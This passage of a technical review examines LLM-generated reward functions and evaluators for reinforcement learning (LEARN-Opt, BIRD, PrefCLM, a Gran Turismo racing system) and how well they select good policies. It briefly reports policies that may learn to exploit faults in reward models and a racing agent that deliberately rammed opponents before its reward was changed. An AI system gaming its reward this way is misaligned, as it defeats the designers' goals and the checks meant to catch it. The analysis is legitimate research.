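A later experiment separates the two more cleanly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, presents BIRD, a benchmark that runs different reward-design methods under the same conditions. BIRD does not include LEARN-Opt, but two of its methods form a similar pair. ERA-S ranks candidates with a hand-written measure that comes with each task, while ERA-U uses ratings from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Everything else is identical, including the written feedback to the reward generator. Each search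 trained 40 policies, as in the LEARN-Opt experiments, but used a far stronger language model, Claude Opus 5.

ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second among eight methods over 21 tasks. Excluding one task on which every method got full marks, ERA-S had the highest average on nine tasks and ERA-U on three, and they tied on another. So a hand-written measure still helped with selection, but a system without one could compete with methods that had it.

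LEARN-Opt's metrics and BIRD's vision-language model may fail in different ways. The model's ratings were least accurate for the best policies, where they missed the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it hard to separate good policies from very good ones. LEARN-Opt's metrics seem instead to fail completely but only occasionally, since its better searches were nearly as good as those with a hand-written metric.

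### How often the council picked the same winner

Cardenoso and Caarls also tested selection without running a full search. They randomly chose 150 sets of results, each containing the recorded data from a group of candidates, and checked how often the council and the hand-written metric picked the same best candidate. They did this for Ant, Humanoid and Franka-Cabinet and averaged the accuracy over the three.

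Accuracy fell as each analyser used more metrics. It rose with the number of analysers but levelled off at three. This tuning experiment led to the choice of three analysers with one metric each.

More metrics made the choice of policy worse. The planner probably proposes the most obvious measure first, such as speed for the ant, and then less obvious ones, which might include smooth movement or low effort. The coder then has to weight them without guidance from the objective, and each added metric reduces the influence of speed on the score.

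But part of this decline may come from how the test defines a correct answer. The hand-written metric for the ant measures only speed, so if an analyser also measures steadiness, its choices will match that metric less often, whether or not they are worse. When Ma and colleagues showed people two running humanoids, most preferred the slower, steadier one. An analyser with several metrics might have made the same choice and still been marked wrong under this kind of test.

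Accuracy also counts all wrong choices equally, whether the chosen candidate is 0.01 slower than the winner or falls over. A user would care much more about the average performance lost through wrong choices. The ablation comes closer to measuring that loss, although it includes the effect of feedback.

A LEARN-Opt search uses no hand-written metrics, but the numbers of analysers and metrics in the council were chosen using hand-written metrics on three of the five tasks in the main comparison. This help is fairly mild, since it sets only two numbers, which are the same for all tasks.

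ERA-U had a similar advantage. Its designers compared 24 configurations by their success on four tasks, but then checked that it still ranked second without those tasks. LEARN-Opt's tuning used every task except Cartpole and Quadcopter, and on Quadcopter its own metrics did clearly worse than the hand-written one.

### Other language models

Cardenoso and Caarls repeated the searches with the larger gpt-4.1-mini, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They also tried using gpt-4.1-nano to write the rewards and gpt-4.1-mini to build the council.

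For almost every model, the average reward function again generalised worse than the default, while the best one beat it on four of the five tasks. The larger models had no consistent advantage, which Cardenoso and Caarls take as evidence that LEARN-Opt can work well with cheap ones.

On the fifth task, Humanoid, only the mixture found a reward that beat the default. This is weak evidence that the stronger judge helped, because the set-up that used gpt-4.1-mini throughout had the same judge and a stronger reward writer, yet failed. With seven set-ups and several attempts each, one success could easily be luck. Cardenoso and Caarls list Humanoid among LEARN-Opt's limitations and suspect that the design works less well as tasks become more complex.

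All of these models were small or mid-sized in 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. A stronger model would probably make fewer coding mistakes, such as averaging signed offsets, but it would still have to guess what "best" means when the objective doesn't define it.

### How much the descriptions give away

LEARN-Opt receives no metric, but its descriptions contain much of the information needed to write one. The Franka-Cabinet description gives the drawer threshold of 0.35 four times, and Cardenoso and Caarls acknowledge that they derived their hand-written metric from this description. That may be why replacing the council made little difference on this task.

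Another possible explanation is that most searches produced no policy that could open the drawer. Every candidate in those searches would then score zero, and no metric could find a good one. The wide variation between searches, with either metric, fits this explanation too. Publishing the selection accuracy for each task separately would help to decide between the two.

The other descriptions give similar help. The cartpole description states that the pole is upright when its angle is zero, which is the target in the hand-written metric. The humanoid description, like the ant's, labels one column as forward speed, and the metric averages that column. The quadcopter description provides the offsets from the target, but the language model has to combine them.

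Including these details is reasonable, because a user has to say somewhere what counts as success. But human judgement about the goal still enters the system, as prose instead of the code that Eureka needs. The same people wrote both the descriptions and the metrics, so the two probably agree more closely than they would if a plant engineer had written one and a programmer the other.

None of the ablations varied the description. A direct test would remove the threshold and the helpful labels, then check how much the council's choices change.

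The choice of threshold can change whether a policy counts as successful. Ma and colleagues counted the drawer as open above 0.39, so a policy that holds it at 0.37 fails under their rule but succeeds under the hand-written metric. According to the LEARN-Opt description, the simulation also resets when the drawer passes 0.39. If the final tests kept that reset, a policy that pulled the drawer wide open would lose points because the drawer would close again, while one that stopped at 0.37 would score on every remaining step. The hand-written metric would then favour the policy that opens the drawer less.

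Descriptions can also contain mistakes. The humanoid description gives 36 observations instead of 75. It also lists 21 actions, while the table of settings in the same paper gives 24. The correct number is probably 21, because the observations include three values for each joint and 12 others (3 × 21 + 12 = 75).

These errors probably don't explain the weak Humanoid results. Forward speed is the second item in the list, so a language model that miscounted the joints would still find the right column for the metric. Some reward terms that use individual joints might be wrong, but Eureka, which reads the source code instead of this description, did even worse on average.

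*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also reports inaccurate task descriptions in its benchmark. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that the language models depend heavily on the quality of the information they receive, and that good descriptions matter more as tasks get harder.

### Choosing between ten searches

LEARN-Opt's strongest results are for the best of ten searches, but LEARN-Opt has no step for deciding which search was best. Each search's own council chooses a winner. Cardenoso and Caarls then scored the ten winners with hand-written metrics, which they say they used for the final evaluation, and took the highest score. The "best" figures therefore describe LEARN-Opt plus a final selection by human-written metrics.

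A user without such a metric can run ten searches but has no automatic way to find the best one. On Ant, picking a search at random gives an expected peak of 6.27, compared with 8.33 for the best search and 7.04 for the default reward. A new task would have no default reward to use instead.

A person could close this gap by watching videos of the ten final policies. Finding the best of ten takes only nine pairwise comparisons, whereas the human judges in REvolve made 1,400. Failures would usually be obvious, since almost anyone can tell an ant running at full speed from one that barely moves. The difference between speeds of 8.3 and 7.8 would be hard to see, but missing it would matter little. For goals that are hard to judge by eye, such as using less energy, the user would still need a measure.

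The councils could also judge the final policies from one another's searches, though Cardenoso and Caarls didn't try this. The metrics are finished code, so thirty analysers from ten searches could vote on all ten policies, provided that the searches used the same names for the data columns. If only a minority of councils were faulty, the rest would outvote them. But the same language model wrote all the metrics, so the councils may share mistakes.

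Running ten searches also takes a lot of computing power, which Cardenoso and Caarls acknowledge is inefficient. When the hand-written metric was available throughout, a single ant search reached 8.12 on average, nearly as good as the best of ten searches without it. A user who can write a metric would therefore avoid most of this computing by supplying it from the start. LEARN-Opt accepts such a metric, and Cardenoso and Caarls present this as an optional improvement.

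The extra searches may be worthwhile for someone who can judge policies only by watching them, because they replace hundreds of judgements during the search with a handful at the end. Cardenoso and Caarls suggest that vision-language models could eventually watch the videos and look for weaknesses in the reward.

### Whether descriptions are easier to write than metrics

Cardenoso and Caarls argue that a written description is easier for users to provide than a metric or source code. Experts in the task may not be programmers, but they can state the goal directly in plain language. Plain language is also more flexible than a formula when the desired behaviour is complex.

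Cardenoso and Caarls's own five tasks don't support the case for generating metrics instead of writing them by hand very well. Each hand-written metric is a single line of mathematics, while the task description for Franka-Cabinet runs to about eighty lines and covers every joint, the meaning and scaling of each sensor reading, and the conditions for ending a run. Cardenoso and Caarls also needed the simulator's source code to write the descriptions. Someone able to write such a description could surely also write a metric like "the share of steps with the drawer open".

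The argument is stronger when one robot has many tasks. Each task would need its own metric, but the ant's description could be reused almost unchanged for running backwards or turning on the spot, with a new one-line objective for each. A manufacturer could write the description once for all its customers. This would work less well for a description like the drawer's, which includes the success rule for one task.

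It is also stronger for goals that people can describe but not easily measure. A user might ask for a humanoid that walks "without looking nervous". That description would contain no threshold or labelled column for the planner to use, and there would be no simple hand-written metric to check the council against. In the five LEARN-Opt tasks, by contrast, success is always measured by an angle, a distance, a speed or the position of a drawer.

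## PrefCLM: combining many evaluation functions written by language models

LEARN-Opt uses its metrics to choose between policies that have already finished training. *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses generated metrics earlier, to produce the reward that a policy trains on. Several language models, or one model prompted several times, write programs that score short stretches of behaviour. PrefCLM combines the scores into preference labels and trains a reward model on those labels.

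### How the labels shape training

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person usually watches pairs of short clips and picks the better clip in each. A neural network called the reward model learns to assign a reward to every step so that the preferred clip tends to have the higher total. The policy trains on these rewards and produces new behaviour, and the person then labels more pairs.

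In PrefCLM, evaluation functions written by language models label the preferences instead of a person. Wang and colleagues used 600 labels for the easiest tasks and 5,000 for the hardest, spread over training.

PrefCLM keeps adjusting a single policy towards the behaviour preferred in the labels, so faults in this code matter throughout training. The policy has thousands of chances to learn behaviour that scores well because of a fault.

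PrefCLM prompts language models to write code that evaluates patterns over the whole stretch, such as trends and smoothness, as well as single steps. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage over ordinary reward functions, which score each step in isolation. But PrefCLM's reward model does the same, using only the current state and action. It can learn to penalise large motor commands, but it can't directly penalise a jump from one command to the next, because detecting a jump requires comparing two steps. So some of the extra information in the labels probably never reaches the policy.

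A language model can also label the pairs itself. In *Beyond Human Preferences*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave a language model short text summaries of two rollouts and asked which was better. This requires a call to the model for every pair. In *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the PrefCLM team, two methods of this kind cost between $55 and $90 per task on average. PrefCLM calls the language model only to write or repair its functions, and anyone can read their code to see what they measure.

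### Two functions for one button

Each language model receives a one-sentence task description and a summary of the environment written as Python code. Wang and colleagues published four of the functions that GPT-4 wrote for a task in which a robot arm has to press a button. The table compares two of them.

| What the function measures | Function 1 | Function 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the button | 50%, as 1/(1 + distance), averaged over steps | 30%, as the share of steps within 0.05 units |
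| Button pressed | Not measured | 30%, as the share of steps with the button within 0.02 units of its target |
| Alignment with the button along one axis | 30% | Not measured |
| Progress | 10%, for moving towards the button along that axis | 30%, for getting closer to the button |
| Smoothness | 10%, for small changes in joint position and speed | 5%, as a penalty for changes in motor commands |
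| Finishing early | Not measured | 5% |

Function 1 would give a high score to an arm that hovers beside the button without pressing it. The benchmark's own expert-written reward gives up to 8 of its 10 points for pressing the button.

Some of the differences that Wang and colleagues value as diversity are mistakes. Function 4 adds two progress terms that have different names but count the same thing. Its term for finishing early is always zero, because it subtracts the number of steps from 25 and the function scores only 25-step stretches. Function 3 reserves 30% of its score for completing the task, but requires the hand's position to equal the button's to the last decimal place, which will almost never happen.

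Function 2 has a subtler fault: it is supposed to reward a steady hand, but it computes one standard deviation over all three coordinates together. A hand at rest scores higher if its three coordinates are similar, so the term depends on where the hand is as well as how much it moves. All four functions would pass PrefCLM's only automatic check, which sends code back to the language model if it crashes.

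Functions 2 and 4 also use 0.78 for the button's target, a value that doesn't appear in the published environment summary. GPT-4 may have memorized it from the benchmark's public code. Wang and colleagues later described PrefCLM as relying heavily on access to environment code, so the method may not work as well on a new robot with closed software.

### Combining the scores

PrefCLM uses Dempster-Shafer theory to merge the functions' scores. This is a method for combining evidence that allows part of the belief from each source to remain undecided. The scores have no common scale, so they cannot be averaged directly, and a majority vote would ignore how strongly each function favours a rollout.

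If an evaluator gives two rollouts the scores x₁ and x₂, PrefCLM first turns them into shares:

s₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) and s₂ = x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)

It then divides one unit of belief, called mass, between the first rollout, the second rollout and "undecided":

u = φ × (1 − |s₁ − s₂|)

m₁ = s₁ × (1 − u) and m₂ = s₂ × (1 − u)

The setting φ is the most mass that an evaluator can leave undecided, which happens when its two scores are equal.

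Suppose φ is 0.5, evaluator A scores the rollouts 8 and 2, and evaluator B scores them 4 and 6. A's shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so its undecided mass is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.20. B's shares, 0.4 and 0.6, are closer together, so its undecided mass is larger, at 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40.

| | First rollout | Second rollout | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Evaluator B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
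| Combined | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from A by every mass from B. The conflict, K, is the total for the combinations in which A and B favour different rollouts:

K = 0.64 × 0.36 + 0.16 × 0.24 = 0.27

The rule discards these combinations and divides the rest by 1 − K so that they add up to 1 again. The first rollout gets the products in which both evaluators favour it, or one does and the other is undecided:

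(0.64 × 0.24 + 0.64 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.24) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.63

PrefCLM would label the first rollout as better, whereas a majority vote would be tied at one each. PrefCLM combines ten evaluators by applying the rule repeatedly, adding one evaluator each time.

An evaluator with a wide gap between its scores can outweigh many others. In this example, it takes five evaluators like B to outweigh A and reverse the label. This is useful if a wide gap means strong evidence, but the gap may only reflect how the language model wrote the formula.

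The undecided option also has less effect than it seems to, because Wang and colleagues set φ to 0.3 in all their experiments. An evaluator that scores both rollouts equally then assigns a mass of 0.35 to each and 0.30 to undecided, and combining evaluators shrinks the undecided mass further. With positive scores, undecided can therefore never have the largest mass, so PrefCLM picks a winner unless the two rollouts tie exactly.

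### Scores that break the formula

The shares change if a constant is added to both scores, even though the gap between them stays the same. Adding 10 to A's scores makes them 18 and 12, which gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4. These cancel B's 0.4 and 0.6, so the clear preference for the first rollout becomes a tie.

Negative scores cause a worse problem because they can reverse a function's ranking. One of the published functions for a walking robot subtracts 100 if the robot has fallen by the end. If it gives 2 to a rollout in which the robot stays up and −98 to one in which it falls, the scores add up to −96. The fallen robot then gets a share of −98 / −96 = 1.02 and the standing robot gets −0.02, so the formula gives the fallen robot almost all the belief.

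Wang and colleagues normalise the scores because each function's scale is unknown, but their formula works only if every score is positive and zero means the same thing for every function. Their prompt requires only a single number that is higher for better performance. Requiring scores between 0 and 1 would prevent the reversal, though some functions' scores would still be closer together than others'.

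### Filtering with a few expert labels

PrefCLM has an optional filter that removes bad evaluation functions before training. An expert labels 15 pairs of rollouts, and each function labels the same pairs. PrefCLM keeps the functions whose labels are similar enough to the expert's, as measured by cosine similarity. The threshold is 0.5 for walking and running tasks and 0.6 for tasks with a robot arm.

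How strict this is depends on how the code represents the labels. If it uses −1 for the first rollout and 1 for the second, a function has to match the expert's labels on at least 12 of the 15 pairs to pass the lower threshold and 13 to pass the higher one. A function that chose labels at random would pass less than 2% of the time.

But the paper defines the labels as 0 for the first rollout, 1 for the second and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose the expert prefers the second rollout in 8 of the 15 pairs. A broken function that gave every rollout the same score would label every pair 0.5, and its similarity to the expert would be √(8/15), or 0.73, which passes both thresholds. The paper also gives the similarity's range as −1 to 1, which is possible only with negative labels, so the code may use the stricter version.

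The 15 pairs come from the start of training, when the policy is exploring and its actions are not yet aimed at the task. A function could agree with the expert on these pairs and still be poor at comparing two attempts in which the arm almost succeeds.

The filter helped most with opening a drawer and walking on four legs, the two tasks that PrefCLM had not fully solved without it. Wang and colleagues also tried using the 15 labels to search for one good function. They adapted Eureka to write 16 functions in each of five rounds and keep the one closest to the expert. This version, called PrefEVO, did worse than ten unfiltered functions. Wang and colleagues blame the evolutionary search, which they consider a poor fit for preference-based training. Another likely reason is that 15 labels are too few to identify the best of 80 functions.

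*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), a later system, does not need the expert. It has a vision-language model label pairs of videos, then selects the reward function written in code that matches the most labels. This avoids training a policy for every candidate and may catch faults that a success measure misses, such as a robot driving in a nail with the handle of the hammer. CoRe also trains a second reward model on the same labels to capture what the code leaves out.

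### Comparison with scripted teachers

Wang and colleagues tested PrefCLM on three simulated robots that walk or run and on three tasks for a robot arm: pressing a button, unlocking a door and opening a drawer. They compared it with scripted teachers, programs that replace human labellers in many such experiments. A scripted teacher adds up an expert-written reward over each of two stretches of behaviour and labels the one with the higher total as better.

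PrefCLM did better than the scripted teacher on the button and door tasks, and about as well on most of the others. It did not beat the scripted teacher on any walking or running task. The score for those tasks is the total expert reward, which the scripted teacher also uses for its labels, so the scripted teacher had a built-in advantage.

Wang and colleagues argue that the running robot trained with PrefCLM moved more naturally than the one trained with the scripted teacher, because it used both legs while the other hopped on its back leg. This seems plausible, since the generated functions also measure things like effort and stability. But the evidence is a set of images, and nobody rated the two gaits.

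These comparisons include PrefCLM with and without the filter. Without the filter, PrefCLM used no human labels, although people still wrote the task descriptions and environment summaries. The next table shows performance at the end of training, averaged over five runs that also used no human labels.

| Functions | Button pressed: PrefCLM | Button pressed: majority vote | Walking score: PrefCLM | Walking score: majority vote |
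|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | – | 479 | – |
| 3 | 37% | 31% | 719 | 598 |
| 10 | 75% | 58% | 847 | 760 |
| 20 | 64% | 50% | 845 | 816 |

The walking score has a maximum of 1,000. Going from one function to ten nearly doubled both results, but going to 20 didn't help. The Dempster-Shafer rule beat majority voting in every comparison. With ten functions, the gap was at least four times its standard error on both tasks, so the rule seems to work better in practice despite its problems with scale. With 20 functions, the gap in walking was small enough to be due to chance.

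Using different language models had no consistent benefit. Compared with three functions from GPT-4, one function each from GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 scored slightly higher on the button task, at 41%, but lower in walking, at 642 compared with 719. Using more functions could make up for a weaker model. Three functions from the older GPT-3.5 reached 582 in walking, compared with 479 for a single GPT-4 function.

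Policies often got worse late in training. With 20 functions, the success rate at pressing the button peaked at 99% and ended at 64%. With ten functions, the success rate on the drawer task peaked at 87% and ended at 40%. Some of this decline may be ordinary instability, but the policy may also have been learning to exploit faults in the reward model. Identifying the best policy from a training run requires a separate measure of success, which the benchmark supplied here. PrefCLM removes the need for a person to write the reward but still leaves the problem of choosing the best policy.

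### Revising the functions after user comments

PrefCLM can also change its functions during training. A user watches the robot and comments in ordinary language, and each language model revises its own function in response. If a user complains that a feeding robot's path to the mouth is too direct, one model might give more weight to smoothness while another adds a measure of curvature. PrefCLM then relabels the stored behaviour with the new functions and retrains the reward model.

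Wang and colleagues tested this with ten people and a physical robot arm that brought a spoon to each person's mouth. The researchers first trained a basic policy in simulation with an expert-written reward. Each participant described what they wanted, and PrefCLM and PrefEVO each adjusted the basic policy to match. The participants tried the adjusted policies and commented three times, with about two hours of training between rounds. PrefCLM used the expert filter in this study.

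At the end, the participants tried the basic policy and both adjusted ones three times each, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale, and were more satisfied with either adjusted policy than with the basic one. They rated PrefCLM significantly higher than PrefEVO for both satisfaction and personalisation.

This is good evidence that people liked the behaviour PrefCLM produced, something few tests of generated metrics check. It is weaker evidence for combining many functions, because PrefEVO had already done worse than PrefCLM in simulation and the study didn't include a version of PrefCLM with just one function.

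PRIMT provides a later test of PrefCLM on a physical arm, this time with no filter and no comments. PRIMT combines labels from a language model, which receives the robot's movements as text, and a vision-language model, which receives key frames. It also adds generated examples of behaviour to the training data. With PRIMT, the arm lifted a block in seven of ten attempts and stacked one block on another in six of ten, compared with four and two for PrefCLM. Ten attempts per task are too few to be sure of the difference, but PRIMT also beat PrefCLM on eight simulated tasks. Wang and colleagues report that on those tasks PrefCLM and the other methods based on language or vision-language models fell behind the scripted teacher, a less favourable result than in the original experiments.

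## Gran Turismo: ranking racing agents by a model's preferences

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designs rewards for agents that drive in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic PlayStation racing game. (Michel Ma, the lead author, is not the Ma who led the work on Eureka.) The goal is to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", which is harder to measure than speed, distance or the position of a drawer. During the search, a vision-language model compares the trained agents in pairs, with no fitness function, and a person comments on the winner of each round.

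The game records finishing positions, so winning is easy to score, but it has no such record of sportsmanship. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), experienced stewards enforce sportsmanship by watching replays and deciding penalties case by case. Sony's researchers had neither precise rules nor a dataset to learn from when they built their racing agent, GT Sophy. In internal tests in July 2021, a week before its first exhibition against top human drivers, the agent deliberately crashed into opponents and blocked them aggressively. Testers at the game's developer warned that it would be disqualified, so the team had to change the reward and train new agents within the week.

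GT Sophy beat the same drivers in a rematch that October. Its reward function has eight components and took experts years to develop, which makes it a demanding baseline for an automated system.

### One round of the search

A round starts with GPT-4o writing ten reward functions. It receives the goal and a list of the variables that describe the cars and the track, but no simulator code. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they put effort into naming and commenting these variables well. GPT-4o first describes each reward in words, as a few components such as progress along the track and a penalty for collisions. Given a second prompt, it turns the description into Python and chooses a weight for each component, and the total reward is the weighted sum. The system runs every function on random data and sends back any that crash to be repaired.

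A filter, explained below, keeps five of the ten. The system trains one agent on each of these for 300 epochs, a fifth of what GT Sophy gets. The shorter runs save a lot of time, since full training takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The agents are unlikely to have finished learning by then, but Ma and colleagues found that they were usually good enough to compare.

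Each agent then starts last in a race against 19 cars driven by the game. Five agents make ten pairs, and GPT-4.1 judges every pair in two steps. It first receives matching 15-second clips of the two agents, at ten frames per second, along with telemetry (the data that the game records for each frame), and describes and compares what the two cars do. After up to 12 such clips, it receives all the descriptions in another prompt and must choose which agent came closer to the goal, with no ties allowed.

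The judging covers only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ends sooner, although a four-lap race lasts 10 to 30 minutes. If an agent drove cleanly at first but rammed the leader on the last lap, the collision would not affect how it was judged.

The system ranks the five agents and keeps the best. One of the researchers watches that agent and writes a comment. The next prompt to GPT-4o contains this comment, labeled as ground truth, along with the code for that agent's reward and the value of each reward component during training. GPT-4o can change a weight, or rewrite, remove or add a component, but is advised to change little at a time.

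Each search trains 20 agents over four rounds. The published algorithm collects the fourth human comment after GPT-4o has written its last rewards, so only the first three comments can affect the result. The search requires far less human work than REvolve.

### Turning choices into a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model converts pairwise choices into a ranking. It gives each agent a positive strength s, and the probability that the judge prefers agent i to agent j is

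P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. The Elo formula has the same form, with a rating equal to 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength. But Elo adjusts ratings after every match, while a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once, so the order of the matches doesn't matter.

Suppose a judge prefers agent A to agent B in two of three comparisons, and B to agent C in two of three, but never compares A with C. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so C's strength can be set to 1. B's must be 2, because 2/(2 + 1) is two thirds, and A's must be 4, because 4/(4 + 2) is also two thirds. The ranking is A, B, C, and the model predicts that the judge would prefer A to C 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the time.

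In the Gran Turismo system, GPT-4.1 judges every pair of agents exactly once, so ranking them by strength always gives the same order as counting wins. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, A comes first under any sensible rule. The best-fitting strength for A is then infinite, so software has to limit it somehow. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three get the same strength. The strength model would be more useful if the system repeated close comparisons or skipped some pairs to save money.

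The same formula is also the usual basis for training reward models on preference labels. In that training, the strength of a rollout is e^G, where G is the total reward the model assigns to it (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*).

### Scoring a reward before training on it

The filter that picks five rewards out of ten uses the trajectory alignment coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) introduced. The filter needs recorded rollouts and earlier judgements about which rollout in a pair was better. Each new reward function scores both rollouts in every pair, and the coefficient measures how often the higher-scoring rollout is the one the judge preferred. This takes very little computing because it doesn't require training a policy.

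If P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the judge agree, and Q the number on which they disagree, then

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where X counts the pairs that only the reward scores as a tie, and Y those that only the judge calls a tie. Without ties, this is simply (P − Q)/(P + Q). It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and a reward that agrees half the time scores 0.

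Muslimani and colleagues give an example with a self-driving car. A safe trip earns a total reward of 10, staying parked earns 0, and a crash earns −50. A car that completes the trip safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward therefore ranks this risky car above the parked one, while most people would do the opposite. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. This is fairly high even though the rankings disagree on whether to accept a crash in every tenth trip.

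In a study, the coefficient helped 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners pick the better of two reward functions for the hunger-and-thirst game that Booth and colleagues had used. They chose correctly 93% of the time when they could see the coefficient and 65% when they could not. The judgements used to calculate it came from the game's true score, so they contained no mistakes.

GPT-4.1 makes the judgements in the Gran Turismo system, and some are wrong. The filter also has very few judgements to use. It has none in the first round, so it cannot distinguish between the ten rewards. Each round adds ten judgements, so the filter has 30 by the fourth and last round.

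Ma and colleagues pooled the 400 preferences from ten searches and drew sets of different sizes to find out how many were needed. They checked how often the reward with the higher coefficient had produced the trained agent that GPT-4.1 preferred. The coefficient was comfortably better than guessing only with about 100 preferences or more. This result may be optimistic, because the preferences used to test the coefficient included the ones used to calculate it.

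Ma and colleagues conclude that the filter probably did little in their experiments. The system in effect trained agents on five of the ten rewards, picked more or less at random. Any benefit from generating several rewards per round must have come mainly from comparing the trained agents.

### How often GPT-4.1 agreed with people

Ma and colleagues tested the judge on ten randomly chosen rounds. Ten people who knew the game watched videos of pairs of agents from these rounds and chose the better one, without knowing which rewards had produced them. At least two people judged each pair. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

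| Judge | Agreement with the human judges |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with telemetry and video | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with telemetry only | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with video only | 63.0% |

Ma and colleagues treat the rate at which two people agree, 78.5%, as an upper bound, but a very good judge could exceed it. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each person finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.785, which makes q about 0.88. A judge that was always right would agree with people 88% of the time. On the same assumptions, GPT-4.1 was right about 82% of the time with both inputs, 78% with telemetry and 67% with video. These figures are rough because some pairs are hard for everyone and the errors are probably not independent.

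Ten rounds contain only 100 pairs, so the gaps between the top three rows of the table could be due to chance. The drop with video alone is larger. GPT-4.1 seems to have relied mostly on the telemetry. The people had only the video and still agreed with one another more often.

If a judge is right 82% of the time, the best of five agents would win all four of its comparisons only 45% of the time. The errors probably harm the search less than that rate implies, because three wins are often enough to come first, and mistakes are more likely between agents of similar quality, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

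The models are now old. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* announced GPT-4o in May 2024, and GPT-4.1 followed in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, GPT-4.1 answers 72.0% of questions about long videos correctly, and GPT-4o answers 65.3%. Current models would probably do better with video alone. OpenAI plans to shut down both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, after which repeating the experiment exactly will be difficult.

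Better vision will not help a model judge if the video does not show what success depends on. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that people's ratings of robot videos matched the benchmark scores well on simple tasks with a robot arm, but poorly where success depended on contact force or exact speed. It recommends giving a model judge such quantities directly, as the Gran Turismo system does with telemetry.

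### Races against GT Sophy

Ma and colleagues ran ten searches with each of three versions of the system. The full version trained five agents per round and used a person's comments. The second also used a person's comments, but it wrote only one reward per round and trained one agent on it, so it had nothing to filter or rank. This version is essentially Text2Reward, an earlier method. The third, a closed loop, trained and ranked five agents per round like the full version, but a language model wrote the comments.

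They then trained new agents on each search's final reward for the full 1,500 epochs. Each agent drove 100 four-lap races, starting from last place. An agent counted as valid only if it stayed within limits on time spent touching other cars and time spent off the track.

| Result | Person's comments, five agents per round | Person's comments, one agent per round | Model's comments, five agents per round |
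|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the conduct limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Searches that beat GT Sophy's average finishing place | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance to the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy's average distance to the leader was 318 m, compared with 549 m for a human expert with over 25 years' experience of the series. The best agent from the full version was therefore clearly faster than GT Sophy, and it took four rounds of search rather than years of expert work. It still relied in part on that work, because all the agents used GT Sophy's learning algorithm and settings. The test covered only one car on one track.

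The evidence for ranking several agents per round is weaker than Ma and colleagues suggest when they write that it clearly improves both consistency and the best result. The differences, 10 against 8 and 3 against 1, are only two searches each and could easily be luck. The full version also trained five times as many agents during the search.

### What the closed loop lacked

The difference between a person's comments and a model's is much harder to attribute to chance. If both versions were equally likely to meet the limits, a gap as wide as 10 to 3 would occur only about three times in 1,000. GPT-4.1 picked the winner of each round in both versions, so the gap must come from the comments. Three comments per search seem to have improved the agents' conduct more than choosing among five agents did.

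The prompt, though, asked the model for a detailed summary of the winning agent's behaviour and told it to give no opinion on whether any of that behaviour was good or bad. A person could write that the car hit too many opponents and needed a larger penalty, while the model could only report the contact. GPT-4o then had to work out that the contact was a fault and how much it mattered. The experiment therefore compares a person's free criticism with a model's neutral description, and the gap might have been smaller if the model had been allowed to criticise.

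The model's summary also came from the same clip descriptions that GPT-4.1 used to choose the winner. If those descriptions missed an illegal shortcut, the ranking and the comment would both miss it, and nothing would prompt GPT-4o to fix it in the next round. A person who watches the video is a separate source of information. In these experiments that person was one of the researchers, whose knowledge of the game and of reward design probably made the comments more useful than an ordinary player's.

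Ma and colleagues observed that without a person's comments, the performance of the reward functions tended to diverge over successive rounds. One closed-loop search produced an agent that beat GT Sophy within the limits, but seven of the ten finished agents were unacceptable. GPT-4.1 compared agents only within a round, so the system, like LEARN-Opt, had no way to choose between searches.

A closed loop can do better with a stronger model, as ERA-U did on robot tasks, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* warns against trusting model feedback as the only check. In that project, a vision-language model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. People noticed the problem when they looked at the clips, and the researchers rendered them again.

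### The weights in the rewards

The 200 reward functions from the full version all rewarded progress and penalised collisions and leaving the track. They differed mainly in their weights. When Ma and colleagues adjusted each function's weights to match their best function, the average correlation with that function rose to almost 1.

The researchers then trained new agents with adjusted weights for two searches that had gone badly. In one, the agents improved. In the other, they finished higher but collided more, even though the adjusted reward was almost perfectly correlated with the good reward. Evidently, two rewards can match on nearly all recorded driving and still produce agents that drive differently.

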